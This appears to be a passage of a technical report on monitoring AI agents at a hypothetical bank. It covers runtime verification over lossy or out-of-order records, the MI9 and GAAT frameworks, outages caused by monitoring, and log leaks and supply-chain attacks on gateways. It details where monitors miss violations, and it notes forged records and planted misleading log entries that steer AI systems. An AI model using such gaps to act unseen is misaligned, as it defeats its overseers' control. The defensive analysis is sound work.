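Signed descriptions would let the bank check who published them and whether anyone had altered them since. A signature could have helped users notice that postmark-mcp didn't come from Postmark, if they knew which signature to expect. It wouldn't have stopped the developer from signing his own malicious version. Signing a description also doesn't cover the code on the operator's servers.

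The bank needs the vendor's logs to find out what happened inside the vendor. These could show which software version checked a passport, whether an employee looked at it and which subcontractor received the image. But the vendor decides what to record, and a dishonest vendor would leave out anything incriminating.

The logs may also disappear before anyone asks for them. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after an earlier check. Many were temporary installations on shared hosting, so an established vendor should be more dependable. Even so, the bank would be safer if it collected the logs regularly instead of requesting them after an incident.

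Least access means giving each tool only the data and permissions it needs, which limits the damage from things the bank can't see. The bank can tell both OpenAI and Anthropic which of a server's tools to enable. On Anthropic's connector, listing the permitted tools is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because if the server's operator renames a forbidden tool, the old entry no longer matches, the renamed tool is enabled by default, and the bank gets no error.

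The bank can also keep applicants' details out of web searches. OpenAI suggests collecting public facts in one request that has only web search, then passing them to a second request that can reach only internal records. The bank could check an employer this way by putting only the company's name in the first request. It can't do the same for the document check, because the vendor needs the passport image. Once the vendor has the image, the bank can't see whether the vendor keeps it or passes it on.

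## What goes wrong when records are missing or late?

A monitor can check only the records that reach it, and even the bank's own machines may fail to deliver some. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017), in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, attribute missing records to network problems, logging failures, sampling, and programs in which only some parts report what they do. Other records arrive late or out of order. For example, less urgent messages from the Mars Science Laboratory rover may arrive days after it sends them (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021, *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*). The bank's records travel a much shorter distance, but its runs last only six minutes, so a delay of a few minutes can mean that the monitor checks a run after it has ended.

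### Checking a rule as records arrive

In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a monitor checks a running program against a precisely stated rule. The program reports each relevant event, such as a bureau query or an account opening, and the monitor updates its verdict after every report. The verdict is "satisfied" if the run will obey the rule whatever happens next, "violated" if no later event can put the breach right, and "undecided" otherwise.

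If a rule requires the agent to query the credit bureau at some point in every run, the verdict starts as undecided and changes to satisfied as soon as the agent makes the query. A rule that the agent must never contact an unapproved address is violated at the first such contact. The verdict can't change to satisfied while the run continues, because the agent might contact an unapproved address in its next step.

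Kauffman and colleagues also describe monitors that split the verdict "undecided" into two. If the rule is that every application must get a decision, the verdict is "presumably true" when no application is waiting and "presumably false" when one is. "Presumably false" means that a decision is still due, not that anyone has broken the rule. A bank could use this verdict to list the runs in which applications are still waiting.

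Some rules can't be violated in a finite time. If a clerk must eventually review every rejected application, a monitor can confirm a review but can't report a breach, since the clerk might still do it tomorrow. Adding a two-day deadline solves this, but the verdict then depends on when things happened and on whether the record of the review reaches the monitor in time.

### Which verdicts survive a gap?

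Kauffman and colleagues study four kinds of damage to a stream of records: a record can disappear, change, repeat, or swap places with its neighbour. Their monitor is designed for a connection that sometimes causes such damage, but it can't detect where the damage occurred. They call a verdict trustworthy if the damage could not have made it wrong.

The rule that the agent must query the bureau at some point can be checked even if the records arrive out of order. If records are lost, though, the record of the query may be among them. No useful rule is completely safe from loss, since a monitor that lost every record would have nothing to base a verdict on. But if the record of a query arrives, the agent made the query, however many other records are missing, so a verdict of "satisfied" is still trustworthy for this rule.

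The table applies this reasoning to four rules a bank might have, assuming that the records that do arrive are accurate.

| Rule | Trustworthy verdict when records may be missing | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must query the credit bureau at least once | Satisfied | The agent made the query, but it appears not to have |
| The agent must never contact an unapproved address | Violated | A forbidden contact goes unnoticed |
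| The document check must come before the account opening | Neither | A proper opening looks improper, or an improper one looks proper |
| A manager must approve each transfer within 60 seconds | Satisfied, for a transfer whose approval arrived | An approved transfer looks unapproved, or an unapproved one goes unnoticed |

A single record can settle either of the first two rules. The other two depend on how two records relate, so a monitor that has only one of them can easily reach the wrong verdict. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns more generally that treating an incomplete stream as complete can hide real violations and produce false ones.

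Repeated records can also cause false alarms. If the harness gets no confirmation that a record arrived, it may send the record again. The bank requires a clerk's approval for a second bureau query about the same person within 30 days, and a monitor that counted the repeated record as a second query would report a breach. The bank can prevent this by giving each record its own identifier, so that the monitor can discard copies.

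A bank can test whether reordered or repeated records could change a rule's verdict without trying every possible combination. Kauffman and colleagues prove that if one change of a given kind, such as swapping two records, can never alter the verdict, any number of such changes can't either. This is because each change produces another stream that the proof covers. They conclude that many of the most common rules can be monitored over unreliable connections.

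The bank can also make the connection more reliable for the records that matter most. If it guarantees delivery of approvals and account openings but accepts that routine progress notes may go missing, it can safely monitor rules that depend only on approvals and openings. Kauffman and colleagues suggest describing a connection's faults this specifically when the operator knows enough to do so.

A monitor can do better still if the location of the gaps is known. Joshi and colleagues developed an algorithm that determines in advance whether a monitor can check a given rule reliably despite a temporary loss of records, and builds the monitor accordingly. They tried it on common types of rule and on records from Google's computer clusters and MPlayer, a media player.

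*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a monitor of this kind, which has an extra state for lost events and can recover once later valid events arrive. For example, the bank might sometimes suspend its document vendor and forbid the agent to upload passports until it lifts the suspension. After a gap in the records, the monitor couldn't determine whether a suspension was in force. Once it received the next record of a suspension starting or ending, it could check new uploads normally, but it still couldn't determine whether uploads made during the gap were allowed.

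### Distinguishing silence from a lost record

When no record arrives, either nothing happened or something happened and its record is missing. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) presents a monitor that can often distinguish these cases.

The monitor starts with one gap covering all of time. Each record that arrives fills in one moment and splits the gap around it. If the first record is of an event in the bank's account system at 10:00:03, the monitor has information about that moment, but gaps remain before and after it.

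Every program numbers its records so that the monitor can distinguish a gap in which nothing happened from one caused by a missing record. If the account system's record 41 is timed at 10:00:03 and its record 42 at 10:00:09, the system did nothing reportable in the six seconds between them. If the monitor receives records 41 and 43 but not 42, it can detect that one is missing. A program with nothing to report can send an occasional "alive" message containing its latest record number, so that the monitor can distinguish a quiet period from a breakdown. When several programs report to the same monitor, it must account for all of them before it can conclude that nothing happened during a gap.

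The monitor then uses three-valued logic: true, false and unknown. Suppose the agent must complete both a bureau query and a document check before it opens an account. If the records show that it never queried the bureau, the monitor returns false even if the record of the document check is missing, because both steps were required. If the records show that it did query the bureau but the record of the document check is missing, the monitor returns unknown until that record arrives.

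Under this logic, a late record can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false", but it can never reverse a "true" or "false" verdict. Joshi and colleagues call a similar property of their monitors "monotonicity", meaning that a verdict stays the same even if someone later recovers the lost records. This guarantee is valuable to a bank that has stopped a payment or reported an employee because of a verdict.

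A simpler approach is to hold the records for a while, sort them by time and then check them. This handles moderate delays, but it also delays reports of violations that the monitor could identify without the rest of the stream, such as the agent contacting a forbidden address. Basin and colleagues' monitor gives a verdict as soon as it has enough records to reach one.

Handling records in any order takes more computing. Basin and colleagues compared their prototype, which can do this, with MonPoly, a tool that needs its records in order. MonPoly was up to 1,000 times faster on some rules. They caution that MonPoly had been optimised several times and the prototype had not.

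The prototype is probably still fast enough for the bank, whose agent takes only about 3.5 steps a second. One test used a rule that a bank must report any transaction above $2,000 within three seconds. The records covered 60 seconds at about 100 events a second. The prototype took less than a second to process them in order and about two seconds when they arrived in the most scattered order tested. More complicated rules were much harder to check, and for some of them out-of-order records increased the prototype's memory use to almost a gigabyte.

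The guarantee also depends on conditions that an agent's deployer can't always meet. The monitor has to know about every program that reports to it, and those programs have to send truthful, consistent records. The bank can arrange this for its own harness and account system, but it can't confirm that the document vendor numbered every record and left none out. If a record is lost for good, the verdict may remain unknown forever.

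Inaccurate clocks create another kind of uncertainty. Suppose a manager has 60 seconds to approve a transfer, and the clocks on the payment system and the approval system can differ by up to five seconds. An approval that appears to come 57 seconds after the transfer may have come 62 seconds after it. When the recorded difference is between 55 and 65 seconds, the monitor can't determine whether the approval was on time, even if it has every record. *Runtime Verification of Traces Under Recording Uncertainty* deals with a related problem, in which a recorder captures what happened but not exactly when, and also uses three verdicts.

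### MI9's records and rules

Most of this research predates AI agents. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) apply runtime verification directly to agents. They developed their framework at the British bank Barclays, although the paper doesn't represent the bank's views. MI9 collects records from an agent, checks them against rules, looks for unusual behaviour and can restrict the agent if it finds a problem.

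MI9 sorts events into three types. Cognitive events include setting a goal, starting a plan and reading from memory. Action events include calling a tool and requesting permission. Coordination events include messaging another agent, starting a subagent and referring a case to a person. Each record also identifies the agent, its risk level and the policies that apply to it.

The events MI9 receives depend on the software used to build the agent. Some frameworks let a monitor register for notifications at many points in a run, while others, such as OpenAI's software kit, mainly provide action events. Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent built on an opaque interface may hide the cognitive events. The bank's monitor would therefore permanently lack records of much of the model's reasoning, even if every record it was supposed to get arrived on time.

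MI9 checks rules about sequences of events with finite-state machines, which are lists of possible situations, called states, with instructions for moving between them. In the paper's example, a manager has to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. The machine starts in an idle state and moves to a "pending approval" state when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager's approval arrives in time, the machine moves to an accepting state. If not, it may report a violation directly to the part of MI9 that restricts agents.

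Rules usually cover fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them. The monitor only has to store each machine's current state, so it needs little memory and can process each new record quickly.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues compared MI9 with two existing tools for recording agents' activity, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with Open Policy Agent, a program that checks actions against written policies. They used 1,033 invented scenarios, mostly set in the drug, finance, chip manufacturing and legal industries, and 362 of them contained no attack.

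| System | Violations detected | Violations with an early warning | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.81% | 67.2% | 57.8% |
| OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| LangSmith with Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

These figures are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform at a real company. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, generated the scenarios and judged the monitoring logs, which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated. The judge used different prompts from the generator and didn't see the correct answers, so it couldn't simply copy them. But closely related models may share biases about what a violation looks like and how a good monitor would describe it. The scores may therefore reflect how Gemini depicts each monitoring system more than how the software handles real records.

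The paper's explanation of the results is also doubtful. It attributes LangSmith's low score to missing cognitive events, where it says most violations begin. But OpenTelemetry didn't receive those events either and still detected almost 94% of the violations, so something else must account for most of the difference between them. If the OpenTelemetry result is right, a monitor can detect most violations without cognitive events, at least in scenarios like these.

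MI9's reported false positive rate is 0.0121%, but the paper calculates this as a share of alarms rather than harmless runs. The bank therefore couldn't use it to estimate how many good applications MI9 would interrupt. The evaluation also doesn't describe any test with missing or late records, so it doesn't support the paper's claims about those cases.

### A late approval looks like a missing one

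MI9 puts records back in order if they arrive within a certain time. It processes later records as they arrive, out of order. According to the paper, this can cause missed violations "but never false positives". Wang, Singhal and colleagues consider avoiding false positives essential for companies because wrongly stopping legitimate work is often worse for them than occasionally missing a violation.

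The paper's own 60-second rule is a counterexample. Suppose the agent calls the transfer tool at 10:00:00 and a manager approves the transfer at 10:00:40, but a network fault delays the record of the approval until 10:01:15. At 10:01:00 the machine has no record of the approval, so it reports a violation even though the manager approved the transfer within 60 seconds.

The table shows this case and several others. It assumes that the machine works as the paper describes and that the delays exceed its reordering window.

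| What happened | What reached the monitor | Machine's verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approved after 40 seconds | Both records, on time | Satisfied | Yes |
| Manager approved after 40 seconds | Approval record 75 seconds after the transfer | Violated | No, false alarm |
| Manager approved after 40 seconds | Transfer record only | Violated | No, false alarm |
| Manager approved after 40 seconds | Approval record first, transfer record later | Violated | No, false alarm |
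| Nobody approved | Transfer record only | Violated | Yes |
| Nobody approved | Nothing | None | No, missed violation |

In the fourth row, the approval reaches the machine while it is idle, so there is nothing to approve. The transfer record then starts the 60-second wait, and no second approval comes.

MI9's claim is true for rules that forbid an action, because a missing or late record can hide the action but can't make the monitor report one that never happened. The 60-second rule, however, is broken when something fails to happen. A monitor can infer that only from the absence of a record, so it can't tell a violation from a lost record.

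Waiting longer would help with late records. If the machine allowed an extra 30 seconds for records to arrive and used the times written in them, it would accept the approval that arrived after 75 seconds. But it would also report every real violation 30 seconds later and still raise a false alarm whenever an approval record never arrived.

Basin and colleagues' method avoids the false alarms by using the third verdict. Suppose the approval system's last record before the transfer was number 812. If record 813 is timestamped 10:01:05, nobody approved anything before the deadline, and the monitor can report a violation. If the monitor has received 814 but not 813, the missing record might be the approval, and the verdict is unknown. The bank's program can then query the approval system directly before doing anything else.

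### If one record in 20 goes missing

A loss of 5% sounds small, but an application at the bank has 30 steps. If each step produces one record, and each record has an independent 5% chance of going missing, the chance that all 30 arrive is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

About 21% of runs would be fully recorded, so about 7,900 of the bank's 10,000 daily applications would be missing at least one record. The average run would lose one and a half records. To record 95% of runs in full, the bank could lose no more than about one record in 600.

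Most rules don't need all 30 records. The rule that a document check must come before an account opening needs two, and about 90% of runs would have both. But suppose the bank opens 6,000 accounts a day and the agent skips the document check for six of them. A monitor that treats its records as complete would raise an alarm for every recorded opening without a recorded check. About 285 of these alarms a day would be false, caused by proper openings where only the record of the check went missing. The monitor would also catch five or six of the real violations, but the bank's staff would have to find them among the false alarms.

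Numbering the steps would get rid of the false alarms, because the monitor could detect a missing record and return "undecided" instead. But it would also return "undecided" for most of the real violations. If the account opening is the last step, the monitor can confirm that the agent skipped the check only if all 29 earlier records arrived, which has about a 23% chance. On a typical day, it would confirm only one or two of the six violations.

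The monitor can still use the numbers to identify which records to request again. The bank controls the harness, so it can have the harness keep a local copy of each record until the monitor confirms receipt. The bank should also have the harness send the total number of steps at the end of each run. Otherwise, if the last three records of a 30-step run went missing, the monitor would have an unbroken sequence from 1 to 27 and no sign that anything was wrong.

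Real losses often come in bursts. Kauffman and colleagues note that even a dedicated debugging connection can run out of capacity and lose data when many events happen at once. If the bank's log server were down for 72 minutes a day, it would also lose 5% of the records, but about 95% of the applications would be fully recorded. About 540 applications would be missing at least some records, and about 460 of those would have no records at all.

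A single average loss rate doesn't distinguish scattered losses from an outage. Scattered losses leave nearly every application with some records but few with all of them, while an outage leaves most applications with complete records and a few hundred with none. An outage is easier to notice, and easier to repair if the harness has kept copies. But it is more dangerous if it has the same cause as the fault the bank is trying to detect. For example, a server failure could make the agent misbehave and also stop the records that would show the misbehavior.

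### What happens during a 20-minute delay

Complete records are of limited use if nobody acts on them in time. Suppose 20 minutes pass between the bank's agent doing something wrong and someone stopping it. The record might take one minute to arrive and the monitor two minutes to analyse it. The alert might then wait 12 minutes for a staff member, who needs another five to understand the problem and respond.

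The run lasts six minutes, so it will have ended long before then. Applications arrive at almost seven a minute, so about 139 more will have begun. If the problem affects only one applicant, the bank may be able to reopen her case. But if the fault is in a tool that every run uses, it could affect those 139 applications and the 42 or so already under way, about 180 in total.

How quickly the bank has to respond depends on what it wants to prevent. If something goes wrong at step 10, the bank has four minutes to intervene before the run ends, but only 12 seconds before the next step, which is too short for staff to respond reliably. To prevent the action itself, the bank needs a blocking check. A faster monitor wouldn't help much in this example, because the monitor accounts for only two of the 20 minutes, while 12 minutes pass before someone reads the alert.

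Delays at real companies can be much longer than 20 minutes. In March 2026, one of Meta's internal agents exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). At the bank, more than 800 applications would begin in that time. The commentary doesn't explain how Meta found the problem or why it took two hours.

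The table compares that incident with three faults described earlier. Not all of them came from an agent's own decisions, but in each case the system kept running with the problem until someone noticed it.

| Problem | Began | Response | Time between them | What delayed the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's agent exposed data | March 2026 | Someone caught it | 2 hours | Not explained |
| Claude Code kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Anthropic fixed it on April 10 | 15 days | Unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce |
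| The postmark-mcp package copied users' emails | September 17, 2025 | Koi published a warning on September 25 | 8 days | The agent's own records didn't show the copies |
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Anthropic began a fix on September 4 | 30 days | Test results were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read |

Only the postmark-mcp case involved a clear gap in the agent's records. The users' email logs could still have revealed the copying, but nobody had compared them with what the agent had asked the tool to send. In the Sonnet 4 case, Anthropic had user complaints and a record of its own traffic change on the same day, but nobody immediately connected the two. More logging would have done little to shorten either delay unless a person or program had also compared the records.

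Srikumar and Nguyen point to a similar problem in computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Reviewing an agent's work can also take specialist knowledge. Srikumar and Nguyen note that when a monitor flags an agent's decision about a new bank customer, the reviewer has to work out whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

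Missing records can make these delays worse. If the bank's staff spent five minutes on each of the 290 or so daily alarms about skipped document checks, three people would need a full eight-hour day to get through them. All but five or six of the alarms would be false, and staff might not reach a real one for hours.

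## How can the monitoring system itself cause failures?

A monitoring system adds software that runs alongside the agent, often on every machine, and sometimes can stop the agent. The system can overload the machines it monitors, halt the service when the monitoring itself breaks, leak the records it holds, or stop an agent that did nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's telemetry outage

On December 11, 2024, a new telemetry service took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video service Sora. OpenAI's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, explains how this happened.

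OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. In each cluster, the data plane does the work customers pay for, and the control plane administers the machines. OpenAI's engineers installed a new monitoring service across all the clusters to get better measurements of the control planes. A configuration mistake made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its control plane.

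Each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster, which also had more machines sending requests. If the work per request rose in proportion to the number of machines, the total load rose with the square of that number. A cluster of 5,000 machines would then have 2,500 times the load of a cluster of 100. This explains how the service could pass its test in a staging cluster the day before and still overwhelm the largest clusters. The engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control planes.

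OpenAI's services find one another through DNS, a directory of network addresses. In these clusters, DNS depended on the control plane, but the models kept running at first because each machine had copies of recent directory entries. These copies expired over about 20 minutes. The services seemed healthy during that time, so the rollout continued.

| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 pm | The rollout to all clusters begins |
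| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers first notice problems; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 pm | The rollout finishes |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

The engineers knew the cause within three minutes of the first alert, but the outage lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes. They needed the control planes to remove the telemetry service, but the overload had locked them out. They regained access by shrinking some clusters, blocking network access to the control planes and adding servers to them.

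If the bank's agent had depended on OpenAI that afternoon, about 970 applications would have arrived before the API largely recovered at 5:36 pm. The bank could only have waited or switched to another provider.

A deployer can overload its own monitoring on a smaller scale. In August 2026, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published advice from a team that runs AI agents. The advice is to avoid labelling measurements with unique identifiers such as session numbers. A metrics server keeps a separate series for each combination of labels, and according to CNCF, labelling by session will crash the server when there are thousands of sessions a day. A bank that labelled one measurement with the application number would add 10,000 series a day.

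### If the monitor stops responding

When a monitor stops responding, the deployer can let the agent's actions go ahead unchecked (failing open) or stop them until the monitor returns (failing closed), which halts the service.

CNCF recommends that tracing fail open, so that if the trace server is unreachable, the agent loses telemetry but keeps running. The agent's program should hold its records in memory and send them in batches, so that a tool never has to wait for the server. But CNCF recommends enforcing hard limits before the agent acts, because a looping agent can use up its budget in seconds, before an alert goes out. These limits include caps on the number of steps, budgets for each tool and a block on identical consecutive calls.

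The advice makes sense for a record that somebody will read later. Failing closed is better when an unchecked action could do serious harm that the deployer can't undo. To compare the two, let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and that a working monitor would have stopped it, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *d* the cost of delaying one action. Stopping is cheaper on average when:

*p* × *L* > *d*

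Suppose the bank's agent opens one account in 1,000 without a document check, so *p* is 0.001, and each delayed opening costs the bank $2. The bank should then hold openings if a wrongly opened account would cost it more than $2,000 on average.

That estimate of *p* comes from ordinary days. An attacker who can crash the monitor can submit a forged passport while it is down, so the real risk during an outage may be much higher. Failing closed removes that opportunity but lets the same attacker halt the bank's service.

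The bank doesn't have to make one choice for the whole agent.

| Step | While the monitor is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a trace | Continue and keep a local copy | The record can arrive later |
| Read the applicant's form | Continue | Nothing changes outside the bank |
| Send a passport image to the vendor | Stop | The bank can't take the image back |
| Open an account | Hold | The applicant can wait, and a wrong opening is hard to undo |

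A system can also fail closed by accident. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies put between their programs and several model providers, and it can also log requests and track spending. According to incident reports from LiteLLM, in April 2026 the gateway froze whenever its database became unreachable, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Its reconnection code was meant to handle such interruptions, but the frozen gateway couldn't answer a routine health check from Kubernetes, which is itself a very simple monitor. Kubernetes therefore killed and restarted the gateway, which turned a short database fault into a full outage for some customers.

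### What the logs expose

An agent's trace is useful because it is detailed, but that detail also makes it worth stealing. The bank's traces contain application forms and credit files, and may contain passport images. If the bank sent them to an outside monitoring company that kept them for a month, one theft could expose the data of 300,000 applicants.

A much milder breach of this kind affected OpenAI in November 2025. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on November 9 that an attacker had copied some of its data. OpenAI received the affected data on November 25 and announced the breach the next day. The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account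 identifiers. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

Mixpanel had no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys from OpenAI, so the attacker got none. The main danger to customers was convincing fake emails. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, but this couldn't recover the data. The case shows that a company can lose customers' data without anyone breaking into its own systems. It is weaker evidence about agent monitoring, because web analytics contain much less than an agent's traces.

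Credentials have reached agents' traces too. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault in its guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of a model. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could log the request's headers, including API keys in plain text. The keys could then appear in spending logs and in OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the traces could read them. Model calls kept working. Braintrust's tracing software also recorded the credentials that customers used with LiteLLM, and Braintrust fixed this by recording only fields known to be safe.

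Attackers have also targeted the gateway itself. On March 24, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes and collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Customers who ran the official packaged gateway were unaffected. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher who says the attackers chose such tools because they run where valuable credentials are likely to be. In August, a security company linked 153 gigabytes of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

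The second attack in that headline took place on October 21, when LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version. LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken access tokens from an internal gateway's logs. The company had seen Claude Code sometimes put a user's GitHub token into a response, which a gateway might then log.

LiteLLM has since said that parts of this early account were inaccurate or incomplete. Its later explanation, reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* and Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, is that an employee put a master key in a public code repository in May and nobody revoked it. The attacker used the key in October to reach another internal system and extract the GitHub token of the organisation's owner. The October attack is therefore poor evidence that attackers read logs,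 but better evidence that a gateway is an attractive target, because the malicious version also tried to copy every provider key stored in the gateway's database. The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times before PyPI blocked it.

### How GAAT turns telemetry into enforcement

If a monitor can act on its records, a wrong record can lead directly to a wrong action. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes such a monitor, called GAAT.

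Each agent's software adds extra fields to its trace records, including how sensitive the data is, which jurisdiction it belongs to and which agents have handled it. The software signs each record. A central service checks the signature and looks for repeated or missing records, and a rules engine tests the record against 25 policies. If the record breaks one, GAAT chooses a response from five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine, numbered 0 to 4. It calculates the level as:

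level = min(4, starting level for the violation + ⌊recent violations ÷ *k*⌋)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. With *k* set to 2, the level rises by one for every two recent violations. Quarantine disconnects the agent from the message system, cancels its access to tools and blocks its network traffic. GAAT also quarantines an agent immediately after a burst of violations, and then only a person can release it.

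Pathak and Jain tested GAAT on five agents that processed online orders containing personal data from the EU. They did ten runs of 500 operations each and planted 25 violations in every run, such as missing consent or data sent to the wrong region.

| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar, a system of access rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
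| Separate checks on each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

GAAT's advantage probably comes from tracking data across several agents. In one example, an order agent passes an EU customer's details to a shipping agent, which passes them to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover looks acceptable on its own, but GAAT's record of the whole path reveals the violation. The other systems lacked that record, so the test was harder for them.

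GAAT typically detected a violation 8.4 milliseconds after the recorded step ended and acted on it at 127 milliseconds. These delays are hard to reconcile with the prevention figures, because Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if GAAT blocked it before the operation finished. GAAT may have stopped longer operations that contained several steps, but it couldn't have prevented a step that had already ended. The table also lists a 27.1% prevention rate for a dashboard that has no automatic enforcement.

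Pathak and Jain report that GAAT prevented 99.7% of violations in a further test on 12,000 records of ordinary operation. About 37 violations got through, which is 0.3% of all 12,000 records. If only 5% of the records contained violations, GAAT would have missed about 37 of 600 and prevented about 94%.

The GAAT evaluation also compared failing open with failing closed. When attackers forged records, 18.4% of the attacks succeeded with GAAT failing open and 1.3% with it failing closed, but failing closed reduced the system's availability by 8.2%. When records went missing, failing closed reduced availability by 11.5%, and 7.7% of the gaps escaped GAAT in either mode because failing closed can't help with a gap that the system never detects.

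### What a wrong record would do at the bank

Suppose the bank adopts GAAT with a rule that passport images from EU applicants must stay in the EU. Its document vendor has moved its servers from the United States to Ireland, but nobody has updated the bank's list of vendor locations. The bank's software therefore labels every upload as going to the United States.

GAAT's signature check wouldn't catch this, because the record was already false when the bank's own software wrote and signed it. The rules engine would correctly apply the rule to the wrong location and report a violation.

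If this violation starts at the alert level and *k* is 2, GAAT would quarantine the agent by the seventh upload. At the bank's usual rate of document checks, this would take less than a minute. The quarantine would stop all 42 or so runs under way, even though every upload had gone to the right place. If the vendor had moved in the opposite direction, the same outdated list would have made GAAT allow every violation.

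A record can also be true but out of date. Suppose the agent really sends seven images to the wrong region and the bank fixes the fault two minutes later. If a network delay holds back the seven records for five minutes, GAAT could quarantine the repaired agent for violations that have already stopped. The quarantine decision depends on the record and the agent's recent history, and GAAT's design includes no step that checks whether the fault still exists. A monitor that returns "unknown" for an incomplete trace would not help, because these records are complete.

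Scattered false alarms could have the same effect. If GAAT wrongly acted on 0.9% of the bank's legitimate steps, it would do so 2,700 times a day, or nearly twice a minute, and about 24% of runs would have at least one false alarm. Most of these false alarms would start as alerts, but if all the runs shared one agent identity and GAAT counted violations over ten minutes, they alone would get the agent quarantined within a few minutes. In another of the paper's tests, with the same rate of violations, the false alarm rate was 0.14%, which would mean 420 wrong interventions a day. Quarantines would then be rarer but would probably still happen several times a day.

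Pathak and Jain give ε + (1 − ε)δ as the upper limit on the chance of a false quarantine, where ε is the share of records corrupted by noise and δ is the false alarm rate. With ε at 2% and δ at 1.1%, the limit is about 3.1%. But it held in only 84% of their 10,000 simulations, because the formula assumes that errors occur independently. A corrected formula that allows for related errors held in 96%. The outdated vendor list is a far more extreme case than either formula covers, since it makes every upload record wrong in the same way.

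Researchers have shown that attackers can plant misleading log entries to make AI systems that manage servers take harmful actions.

### Are these ordinary engineering faults?

Many of these failures would be familiar to any experienced engineer. David Mauskop works at Render, which runs its own Kubernetes clusters. In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024) recognised the problem from his own experience and argued that, if OpenAI's setup resembled Render's, a few lines of configuration could have made the problem much less severe. No AI model's behaviour contributed to that outage.

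OpenAI promised familiar remedies. It would introduce changes in stages while monitoring both the services and their control planes, give engineers an emergency route into the control planes, and make its services less dependent on them. The bank could likewise run its monitor on separate machines, with an off switch that works when everything else is overloaded. It should also wait long enough between stages for faults to appear. OpenAI's rollout took 29 minutes, and stored directory entries hid the problem for much of that time.

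A company that knows a remedy may not keep it in place. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its packaged releases and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish them. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company relaxed the publishing rule in the week of the October attack so that two engineers could send out fixes every day.

Redaction, the removal of secrets before a record is stored, can also fail. An older version of LiteLLM masked only the first five characters of each API key, according to the security company Intruder. In September 2026, a masking step caused an outage. LiteLLM had begun masking credentials in its record of failed requests, but the masking code copied the record so that it roughly doubled in size with every retry. When one customer's model provider kept failing and another component was also unreachable, the gateway logged the growing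 record in full. One process reached 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's gateway servers crashed repeatedly over three days.

Agents make redaction harder because secrets can appear anywhere in the text a model reads or writes. Recording only safe fields, as Braintrust now does for request settings, keeps a key in a header out of the logs. But if Claude Code puts a key in the middle of a response, the bank can only exclude it this way by not recording responses, which its monitor needs.

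An agent's normal behaviour can also change without the deployer doing anything. To detect missing records, GAAT learns the usual order of an agent's steps from about 8,000 ordinary traces, then raises an alarm when a sequence looks unlikely. It sets the threshold so that about 5% of the sequences it learned from would trigger an alarm. If the bank applied this to whole runs, it could expect around 500 alarms a day even when every record arrived. If the model provider then changed the model and the agent began taking its steps in a different order, the number could rise sharply. Most of the gaps GAAT missed in testing also involved unfamiliar behaviour, such as new retry patterns.

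Stopping an agent partway through a task can create more problems than restarting an ordinary web service. If the bank quarantined its agent and then restarted the 42 interrupted runs from the beginning, the agent would repeat every bureau query it had already made. Each repeat without a clerk's approval would break the bank's 30-day rule. GAAT would count these as new violations and could quarantine the agent again.

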